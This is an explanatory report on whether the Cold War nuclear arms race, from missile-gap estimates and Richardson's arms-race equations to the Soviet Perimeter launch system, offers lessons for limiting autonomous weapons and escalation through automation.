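# Whether the Cold War arms race offers lessons for limiting autonomous weapons and the risk of escalation through automation

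## What are autonomous weapons, and what was the Cold War arms race?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In the Cold War arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear forces, largely in response to each other, until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Since the mid-2010s, AI researchers, campaigners and military analysts have looked to that race for guidance on autonomous weapons. Some see it as a warning about where arms races lead, others see it as evidence that bitter rivals can agree to limits, and a fair number doubt that it offers much guidance.

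### Autonomous weapons and their neighbours

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person switches it on, its sensors measure things such as heat, movement, shape or radar signals. The weapon applies force to whatever matches a "target profile" the person has chosen, for instance the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle.

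An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A landmine qualifies, and Zachary Kallenborn's *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, published by Brookings, traces the idea to the American Civil War, when Confederate forces laid a sheet-iron mine that exploded under a soldier's weight. A modern example is the Harop, an Israeli "loitering munition", which is a small aircraft with a 50-pound warhead that waits over an area and then dives into a target. According to TWZ's *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims*, it can detect a radar site's emissions and attack the site on its own. Pakistan says India used dozens of them in May 2025; India did not say what it had fired at Pakistani air defences. An operator can also use the Harop's camera to track and strike a moving target. In that mode a person selects the target,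 so whether the Harop is an autonomous weapon depends on how it is used.

People make all the targeting decisions for a remotely piloted drone. The most familiar examples are the small first-person-view drones used in the war in Ukraine, which a pilot steers by video link. This was still the norm in mid-2026. Despite its title, Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* reports that with most modern combat drones, an operator identifies the target, chooses when to attack and controls the flight.

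Jamming has pushed both armies towards partly autonomous drones. A drone with machine vision can store the image of a target and keep homing on it after the radio link fails, but the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that such drones still needed people to tell targets apart. In American usage these weapons are "semi-autonomous", which a bill in the US Congress, published on govinfo, defines as intended to engage only targets that a human operator has already selected.

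Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 in which drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The account became public only in June 2026 and is unconfirmed. The test was a one-off, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Mathrubhumi's *Nvidia-powered Russian AI drones can select targets without human control* relays a New York Times report in which Ukrainian officials and investigators who examined wreckage described Russian drones that choose targets with no operator controlling the final decision. An older claim, about a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya in 2020, remains unresolved after a UN report and a Turkish denial. The evidence for autonomous attacks on people is growing but is weaker than the headlines suggest.

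Automated defences under human supervision are harder to classify. People take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, as Brookings notes, while one German system for protecting vehicles can respond to an incoming rocket-propelled grenade in less than one millisecond. This is why navies have long relied on guns such as the American Phalanx, which fires at incoming missiles at close range while an operator watches and can call it off. Such weapons were in regular service in 2025, and the ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons, or at least as weapons with autonomous modes, because nobody has to approve each shot. They differ from the machines that campaigners fear because militaries use them against missiles and other military objects, usually away from civilians, with a supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC found in 2025 that most autonomous weapons still operated within similar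 limits, but that swarms, "offensive" loitering munitions and a widening range of targets were putting those limits at risk.

Militaries use the term "decision support" for software that proposes targets for people to approve but does not fire weapons itself. NATO bought one such system in 2025, a version of the American company Palantir's Maven, which combines data from many sensors and marks possible targets for staff to review. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes these tools, but in practice the boundary depends on how carefully staff review the targets. An officer who approves a long list in a few seconds is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and may be adding little judgment of their own.

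Governments took more than a decade to agree on even a working definition. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed on one in early September 2026 within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons by consensus. It covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. In an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair stresses that "capable" refers to what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. The definition includes weapons that choose their own targets within a category, which the chair distinguishes from weapons used against a particular enemy formation that the attackers have identified themselves.

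Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that a test based on capability could cover sensors and analytical software merely because they might feed a targeting network. The US military follows its own directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The working definition has not led to treaty negotiations, which the United States and Russia opposed at a UN conference in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

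### The nuclear arms race, 1945 to 1991

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more that August. The Soviet Union became the second country with the weapon when it tested its own in August 1949, sooner than most American officials expected. By the mid-1950s both countries had hydrogen bombs, which can be hundreds of times more powerful.

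The United States had a large advantage in these years. American bombers at bases around the Soviet Union could reach Soviet cities, while few Soviet aircraft could reach the United States and return. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket developed as an intercontinental missile. Such a missile could travel between the two countries in about half an hour, and neither had a defence against it. Americans began to worry that they were on the wrong side of a "missile gap", though the gap was in their favour. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 the United States still had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union.

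After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union built quickly, and by about 1970 it had roughly matched the American force of intercontinental missiles. By then both sides had put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, where an attacker would struggle to destroy them all, so each country could devastate the other no matter who fired first. Both kept building, and their combined arsenals peaked in the mid-1980s at more than 70,000 nuclear weapons. *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) cites this figure at the start of its comparison with AI. The superpowers also negotiated limits, from a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 to the START treaty of July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved that December.

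### Why vulnerability could be stable

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing would-be attackers that they would lose more than they could gain. Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation, which is credible only if a state could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. This ability is called second-strike capability, and when both sides have it, the result is mutually assured destruction. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue that the relative peace between nuclear-armed states in the twentieth century was partly due to this condition, which also led both superpowers to reduce the role of pre-emptive attack in their war plans.

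In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the balance is stable only when "neither, in striking first, can destroy the other's ..." a criterion that does not mention the size of the arsenals.

Putting more warheads on each missile can give the advantage to whichever side strikes first, even when both sides have equal forces. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, each missile carries one warhead, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. An attacker that fires all its missiles destroys 50 and has none left, while the other side still has 50, so striking first leaves the attacker worse off. If each missile carries ten warheads instead, 20 missiles carry the 200 warheads needed to destroy all 100 silos, and the attacker still has 80 missiles.

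Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. It holds when each missile carries one warhead but fails when each carries ten. Even a government that does not want war must then consider that its rival is also calculating the advantage of striking first. Submarines at sea restore some stability because an attacker cannot find them.

Beyond the analogy, autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons are directly connected through a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues note that machine learning could in principle help a state find and track the mobile missiles and submarines its rival needs for a second strike. They also expect the states most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation. Perimeter, the Soviet back-up system for sending launch orders after an attack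 had killed the leadership, is a partial precedent.

### Three ways to escalate

Escalation is an increase in the scope or intensity of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. Analysts classify escalation by what the actor intended, and the Cuban missile crisis included each kind.

Escalation is deliberate when a state takes a step that it knows its rival will see as intensifying the conflict. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba to stop more Soviet weapons from reaching the island. His administration called it a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war, which suggests that it knew the step was an escalation.

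Accidental escalation results from an unintended act, such as a malfunction, a human error or an unauthorised attack. On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane flying to the North Pole strayed over Soviet territory, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The plane got home, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber.

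Inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate act crosses a rival's threshold without the actor knowing it. Also on 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. The crews meant them as a signal and did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. An officer on the submarine later said that the captain thought war might have started and ordered the torpedo made ready, before others talked him out of it. Some people who have studied the episode do not accept that account.

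Neither of the last two incidents led to war, and Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident. They add that nuclear-armed states have spent vast resources on keeping the risk down, so the absence of accidental wars is weak evidence that the risk was small. Better engineering and tighter procedures can make a stray flight less likely, but they do little when a commander carries out a plan correctly and has misjudged what the other side will tolerate.

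### How the comparison entered the debate

The idea of an arms race in autonomous weapons reached a wide public in July 2015, when the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Its early signatories included more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) presents the choice as whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. The signatories warned that a race is "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead, and they asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

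The letter described autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Because autonomous weapons don't require the costly, hard-to-obtain materials that nuclear weapons do, the signatories expected them to become cheap, ubiquitous and available to terrorists and warlords, the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The letter mostly cited non-nuclear precedents for limiting them, namely the bans on chemical and biological weapons and on blinding lasers, although it also cited the treaty against nuclear weapons in space.

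The roboticist Anca Dragan, whom Conn interviewed in 2017, drew a closer nuclear parallel, describing the prospect of autonomous weapons as "the equivalent of very cheap and easily accessible nuclear weapons." In the same article, the computer scientist Dan Weld raised a problem that Cold War negotiators would have recognised. He said that an arms race takes at least two sides, and each can claim that it is only improving its own weapons and that the other should relax.

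The comparison makes two claims. The first is that the dangers are similar: mutual fear will again drive rivals to build weapons, and machines working fast on poor information could start or widen a war that nobody wanted. The second is that the treaties, hotlines and inspections that restrained the superpowers could also restrain states with autonomous weapons. One can accept either claim and reject the other. Analysts could count missile silos in satellite photographs, but new software may be enough to turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. If so, the Cold War danger could return without the means once used to check it. On the other hand, a hotline might be worth having between two states whose drones keep meeting at sea, even if their rivalry looks nothing like the Cold War.

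## What drove the nuclear arms race, and do the same forces drive autonomous weapons?

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, blamed the nuclear build-up on an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each superpower armed because the other did. The idea rests on the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make its rival less secure, so the rival responds, even if neither wants a war. If that is what drove the nuclear race, any two states that fear each other could start a similar one in autonomous weapons. But some evidence from Soviet archives points to pressures inside the Soviet Union, and a race driven by domestic pressures would need different remedies.

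### How arms can feed on arms

Between the world wars Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, put the action-reaction idea into two equations. X and Y stand for the yearly arms spending of two rival states:

change in X = rY − aX + g

change in Y = sX − bY + h

The reaction terms, r and s, measure how strongly each state responds to the other's arms. The burden terms, a and b, measure how much the cost of each state's own arms restrains it. The grievance terms, g and h, cover whatever would make a state arm even if its rival had no weapons, such as a territorial claim.

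Suppose both states start from nothing, both burden terms are 1 and both grievance terms are $10 billion. Each side's spending then depends on how strongly the two react:

| Year | Reaction terms of 0.5 | Reaction terms of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10bn | $10bn |
| 2 | $15bn | $25bn |
| 3 | $17.5bn | $47.5bn |
| 4 | $18.75bn | $81.25bn |
| Long run | settles at $20bn | grows without limit |

Spending settles when the product of the burden terms (a × b) exceeds the product of the reaction terms (r × s). With reaction terms of 0.5, an extra dollar from one state leads the other to add 50 cents, which draws a reply of 25 cents, and the increases shrink toward zero. With reaction terms of 1.5, the replies are $1.50, then $2.25, and they keep growing. Because the condition multiplies the two reactions, a calm state can keep spending from growing without limit even when the other is nervous. If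 the terms are 1.5 and 0.5, their product is 0.75 and spending levels off, though at $100 billion for the nervous state and $60 billion for the calm one.

Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Still, they suggest a reason to worry about autonomous weapons. If the equations count weapons instead of dollars, cheap weapons shrink the terms for the burden of arming, which hold the buildup back. A level of mutual suspicion that once allowed a stable balance may then no longer allow one.

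### The missile gap and the multiple warhead

The equations assume that each state knows what the other has, but in the late 1950s the United States did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had. After Sputnik, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961, the agencies had used satellite photographs to cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers.

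Kennedy's administration built a large missile force anyway, eventually including 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. McNamara conceded in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union, however, had to respond to real missiles. The episode fits the action-reaction account, with the important qualification that the Americans were reacting to an estimate that was wrong by a factor of twenty or more.

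A similar fear led to multiple warheads. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow, and some American analysts suspected that another Soviet system, which turned out to be for shooting down aircraft, was the start of a nationwide missile defence. The cheapest response was to put more warheads on each missile, so that the defenders had more to shoot at. One hundred perfect interceptors can stop 100 missiles carrying one warhead each, but if each missile carries three, 200 warheads get through. The United States deployed the Minuteman III, with three separately aimed warheads, in 1970, and the Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles from 1974.

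The United States kept putting multiple warheads on its missiles after a 1972 treaty limited missile defences, even though multiple warheads made a first strike more attractive to both sides. The American military had other uses for them, notably covering more targets without paying for more missiles. Soviet missile defence therefore helps explain why the programme began but does little to explain why it continued.

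### Pressure from inside

The best-documented case for domestic causes is the Soviet build-up of the 1970s. Pavel Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t*, reconstructed it from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. In the late 1960s the state bureaus that designed Soviet missiles were fighting over what to build next, a dispute insiders called the "small civil war". Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, recounts that each bureau had its own strategy to go with its own missile. A government commission chose the strategy of riding out an American attack and then retaliating, which meant hardened silos and multiple warheads.

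The Soviet Union then built three new types of multiple-warhead missile. Podvig finds that it chose these three largely to satisfy the design bureaus and to keep down the cost of converting silos. It planned to have 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on land-based missiles by the early 1980s and not to increase the number after that. Podvig attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of the military industry and the lack of any way to restrain it.

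American intelligence agencies, however, predicted about 10,000 such warheads by 1988 and believed that new Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of a target, when the test results pointed to 350 to 400. That difference matters a great deal against a hardened silo. In 1981 the agencies judged that a well-executed Soviet strike could destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached that level in 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved. By then, fear of a "window of vulnerability" had helped to justify a new American land-based missile, a more accurate submarine missile and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme.

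In the early 1990s, former Soviet officials gave a Pentagon contractor a similar account of their own side. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the results in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. According to the contractor's study, industry delivered more weapons than the armed services asked for, including some they did not want, and the design bureaus ran an "internal arms race", producing different missiles for the same purpose. When some officials proposed making fewer missiles, industry chiefs objected that people would lose their jobs.

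This testimony calls for some caution, because retired generals had an obvious interest in blaming the industrialists. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely convinced that industry had determined the size of the force. The same interviews also contain plenty of evidence that the Soviets were reacting to the United States. Nearly all the officials said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. They had seen in satellite photographs that American silos stood close together with little protection, and concluded that weapons so easy to destroy must be meant for firing first.

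The two accounts are compatible. Rivalry with the United States explains why Soviet leaders would pay for a large missile force, while the bureaus explain why it contained so many types and why nobody stopped them. The Americans then reacted to that force as though it had been planned to win a nuclear war. Restraint by one side should slow the other if each is mainly reacting to its rival, but if industry is the main driver, the other side may not reciprocate unless an agreement also binds the people who build the weapons.

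### Is there an AI arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that there was no AI arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormal, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more roughly comparable rivals, caused by their competition and not by domestic forces. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, to be normal. In an arms race, the rate exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, and judged this far too little to qualify. He added that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 percent and called the US-China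 contest an "adoption competition", which the military better at absorbing the technology would win.

The argument has a weak point even on its own terms, because Wallace's test concerns the rate of growth and 0.7 percent measures only the budget's size. This budget is small, but it has grown very fast.

The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own budget line in its request for fiscal year 2026, at $13.4 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The Pentagon's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and another $58.5 billion for AI and command networks, together almost 8 percent of a $1.45 trillion request. These categories are broader than those behind the 2020 estimate, so the comparison is rough. The Pentagon's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes over $74 billion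 for drones and defences against them, slightly more than the $71.4 billion for nuclear forces.

Most of this money would not buy autonomous weapons. The centrepiece is a $53.6 billion programme called Drone Dominance. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) lists $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for stopping enemy ones, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.3 billion for institutions and staff, and only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy". The AI funding includes $46.0 billion for computing infrastructure.

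The Pentagon also doesn't have the money yet. Drone Dominance and the computing infrastructure both depend on $350 billion that Congress would have to pass separately, through a budget procedure called reconciliation. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said in November 2026 that a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Without the $350 billion, the request for autonomous systems, AI and command networks falls to about $27 billion, or 2.5 percent of the remaining budget. The final figure will probably be higher, because Senate appropriators want to move nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into the ordinary budget, and drones are among their priorities.

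The claim that spending is too small to matter now looks outdated, at least for the United States. American military spending as a whole also now passes Wallace's growth test, having risen by 17 percent between fiscal years 2025 and 2026, before adjusting for inflation. It is harder to establish whether a rival's spending also passes the test and whether competition is causing the growth.

### Whom is the United States racing?

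Some of the American effort is a reaction to China. In 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones. It wanted them particularly for the Pacific, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies its additions, including drones, by citing the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

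However, officials also give reasons that have little to do with any rival's stockpile. Presenting the 2027 request, the acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, told reporters that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026). In Richardson's terms, this lesson from other countries' wars belongs with the grievances, because it would raise spending even if China had stopped making drones. The Pentagon also promoted its wider spending on new weapons as a source of hundreds of thousands of jobs, an argument that would have been familiar to Soviet industry chiefs.

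Replicator's history suggests that a rival alone is not enough to sustain an autonomous weapons programme. By 2025 Replicator was struggling, which Defense One (2026) attributes to congressional criticism, inconsistent funding and the lack of a permanent institutional home. Late that year the Pentagon folded it into a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The administration then proposed raising the group's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). China had been the stated reason for Replicator throughout, so the threat alone cannot account for the jump. Political backing at home had grown, and there was a great deal of new evidence from the battlefield.

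If the money arrives, autonomous weapons will gain the kind of domestic constituency that Soviet missiles had. Senators have proposed a separate command for robot warfare under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Makers of conventional weapons, who have their own supporters in Congress, stand to lose. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that without the extra funds the department would consider giving up some of its most expensive conventional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

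### China, Russia and Ukraine

China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in 2025, faster than Wallace's normal rate but slower than in an arms race. The published budget has no line for autonomous weapons, but China has been developing them. It made "intelligentised" warfare part of its official military thinking in 2019, and at a parade in Beijing in September 2025 it displayed large uncrewed submarines and combat drones designed to accompany fighter aircraft. This programme could be a response to the United States, or it could equally be part of a modernisation with target dates of 2035 and 2049 that China set before Replicator existed. The public evidence is not enough to tell which, and American planners are once more working from estimates.

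Russia and Ukraine react to each other far more directly. President Putin said that Russia produced more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, and Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, roughly three times as many as the year before. The great majority needed a pilot, but jamming gives both armies a continuing reason to make drones more autonomous. When one side finds a way around jamming, such as fibre-optic cable or machine vision, the other soon develops a countermeasure. This cycle often takes months or less, whereas a Cold War missile took years to develop.

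This build-up is a clear case of action and reaction, but calling it an arms race in the Cold War sense would be a stretch. Russia's invasion started it, and the armies buy what helps them survive. An agreement that reassured each side about the other's intentions might have slowed the missile race, but it would not slow this build-up while the fighting continued.

### What the nuclear parallel leaves out

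Some writers find the nuclear parallel close anyway. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how the United States tried to lock in its early nuclear lead, the lead shrank, and both superpowers then sought new advantages until the instability pushed them into negotiations. They suggest that a similar history is unfolding with AI. They also concede that AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons in that private companies lead its development, it needs less physical infrastructure than a bomb, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

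CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* goes further, attributing competition in AI to profit and noting that the leading companies are not building weapons. That is a fair description of chatbots, but it fits autonomous weapons poorly, because armies are the customers and governments decide how many to buy. Although it can go bankrupt, a company that sells drones to a defence ministry is more like a Soviet design bureau than a chatbot company.

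### A race to decide and to deploy

Scharre thought that states could be trapped in a competition over speed even if they spent little on military AI. In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if a rival let machines make decisions, and the machines decided faster than people but sometimes badly. The obvious response is to automate as well. Scharre compared this to an arms race in biology, where predators and prey both evolve to run faster and neither gains on the other. Two armies could likewise give up human control step by step, gain no advantage over each other, and end up in a kind of war that neither can manage.

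A military that believes it is behind may also skip some testing to put weapons into service sooner. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition that later caused a crash in April 2000, killing 19 people. The case illustrates the danger of skipping tests, but it is weaker evidence about arms races because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline and no rival was building a competing aircraft.

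Richardson's model helps explain why this sort of race could still be hard to stop. Building more missiles costs more money, which eventually slows the buildup. But cutting tests saves money at first, and the harm appears only later, as accidents. Militaries have a reason to resist such cuts, because commanders want weapons that work and obey them. But commanders can want reliable weapons without having the means to check them. In 2019, Scharre notes, the RAND Corporation found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications would perform safely.

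He advised governments to stop talking about an AI arms race, because the phrase encourages rivals to take shortcuts. By contrast, Lawfare quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" between people and AI. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half, citing savings and duplicated work rather than competition with China.

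## How far did the superpowers automate nuclear retaliation, and did it make them safer?

Robert Work's worry about rivals that let machines decide has a Cold War precedent in Perimeter, the Soviet system popularly known as the Dead Hand. From the 1970s, Soviet officers feared that an American strike would kill their leaders before anyone could order retaliation, so they built Perimeter to make sure a launch order could still go out. It came closer than any other known system to taking a nuclear decision away from humans, though the people who worked on it have never agreed on how close.

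### Why Soviet officers wanted a back-up

Second-strike capability requires surviving missiles, someone alive to order the launch, and a way to get the order to the silos. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) draws on interviews with former Soviet officials that Hines led for a Pentagon contractor. One of the officials, the missile tester Aleksei Kalashnikov, had calculated that only two of every 100 silos that survived an all-out American attack would be able to launch. A research institute of the missile industry estimated six, and the Strategic Rocket Forces' own institute estimated ten. The Soviet military also had only one communications cable between Moscow and the Far East.

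The worry grew in the early 1980s, when the United States prepared to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, a few minutes' flight from Soviet territory. Vitalii Kataev, the Central Committee adviser, told Hines that the missiles could not reach most Soviet silos, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. The United States said the missiles could not reach Moscow either.

### From alarm to launch

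In peacetime, according to Podvig, the Soviet system was physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a "preliminary command". After an early-warning alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call, which probably had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from portable terminals. This command only opened the channels that could carry a launch order. The General Staff then waited for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

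Leaders who survived could then order a launch or decide against one. Perimeter was for the case in which they did not survive. The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped to develop Perimeter, later described the conditions as a series of checks:

1. Has a senior official switched the system on?
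2. Do seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors indicate that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil?
3. Is there still a link to the General Staff's war room? If there is, and no further signs of attack appear for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone who can order retaliation is alive.
4. If the link is dead, launch authority passes to the crew on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

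The crew's order would go to a small number of command missiles, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. Their silos could withstand about 3,400 pounds per square inch, compared with something over 1,400 for ordinary Soviet silos. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes the command missiles flying over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and transmitting launch orders directly to the nuclear missiles below. Those missiles would fire without any action by their local crews.

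The Soviet Union rehearsed this on 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad, activating a special radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia. The missile flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space to an SS-18, one of the largest Soviet missiles, which left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart, which at first looked like an ordinary test.

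The exercise is good evidence for the second half of the sequence, from the radio station to the silo. It is much weaker evidence for the first half, because General Staff officers had switched the system on, the sensors had no nuclear explosion to detect, and outside observers of the two missiles could not tell whether a person or a circuit had released the first one.

### How automatic was it?

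Blair, a former American launch officer, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had confirmed key details. He reported that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". That would make the crew technicians rather than, as in Yarynich's account, the last people who could refuse. By 2007 Blair himself was calling the system semi-automatic.

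The officials who spoke to Hines contradicted one another. Colonel-General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in December 1992 that a system could launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. He said that light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger it, without anyone pushing a button. When asked whether an earthquake might trigger it too, he replied that the system was normally off and meant only for a crisis.

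Kataev gave a similar account six months later. He described two ways of firing the command missiles. The centre could launch them itself if it had too little time for normal procedures, or it could "unblock" them, after which sensors would launch each one automatically. Officials would unblock them, he said, only if they expected to be dead by the time the missiles fired. Later writers often cite Kataev as confirming that the Dead Hand was operational by the early 1980s, but he was asked whether "the missiles" were operational and may have meant only the command missiles.

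Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of the missile industry's main research institute, said he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and won approval for it from the institute's head and a Central Committee secretary. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it. Surikov said Akhromeev did so on the advice of Korobushin, who had told Hines that the system existed. General Andrian Danilevich, who had spent years writing strategy for the General Staff, also said the Soviets had dropped the idea. Burr and Savranskaya quote his explanation that the Soviets found automatic systems "too dangerous and unreliable".

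Hines concluded that the Soviet Union very probably deployed the command missiles, and that the automatic trigger probably reached the design stage and possibly the prototype stage. He could not establish that the Soviets had fully deployed the trigger.

Podvig has since added evidence from Soviet documents. In the 1980s officials discussed an automatic mode that the leadership could switch on during a "threatening period", notifying the United States when it did. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated in that mode. This evidence deserves more weight than the interviews, because the documents date from the period and the interviewees were recalling secret work years later, some with reputations to protect. It is also consistent with what Surikov and Danilevich said.

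The Soviet Union most likely automated the delivery of the order but kept a person involved in the decision. Podvig acknowledges that the crew's freedom to act is unknown. If the crew had strict instructions to launch whenever the indicators agreed, it would have added little judgment of its own.

### The American answer

The United States had the same fear and dealt with it largely through predelegation, which gave subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated conditions. According to Blair, American commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions were much the same. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force also kept a general aboard a flying command post around the clock, code-named Looking Glass,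 to take over if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground.

Retaliation could be close to automatic even when a person gave the order. Until October 1968, standing American instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing after an attack, even if only one of them had attacked. The general giving the order would have had very little to decide. President Johnson's advisers considered this dangerous, and he approved new instructions under which the general could order a limited response.

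The United States also had communication rockets. From 1967 to 1991, a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, to broadcast launch orders if other links failed. Hines considers the Soviet command missiles similar in concept, and Korobushin presented the Soviet system as a better version of the American use of airborne command posts. The important difference was that Soviet missiles could fire with nobody at the controls, while American crews would have had to receive the message, check its codes and turn their keys.

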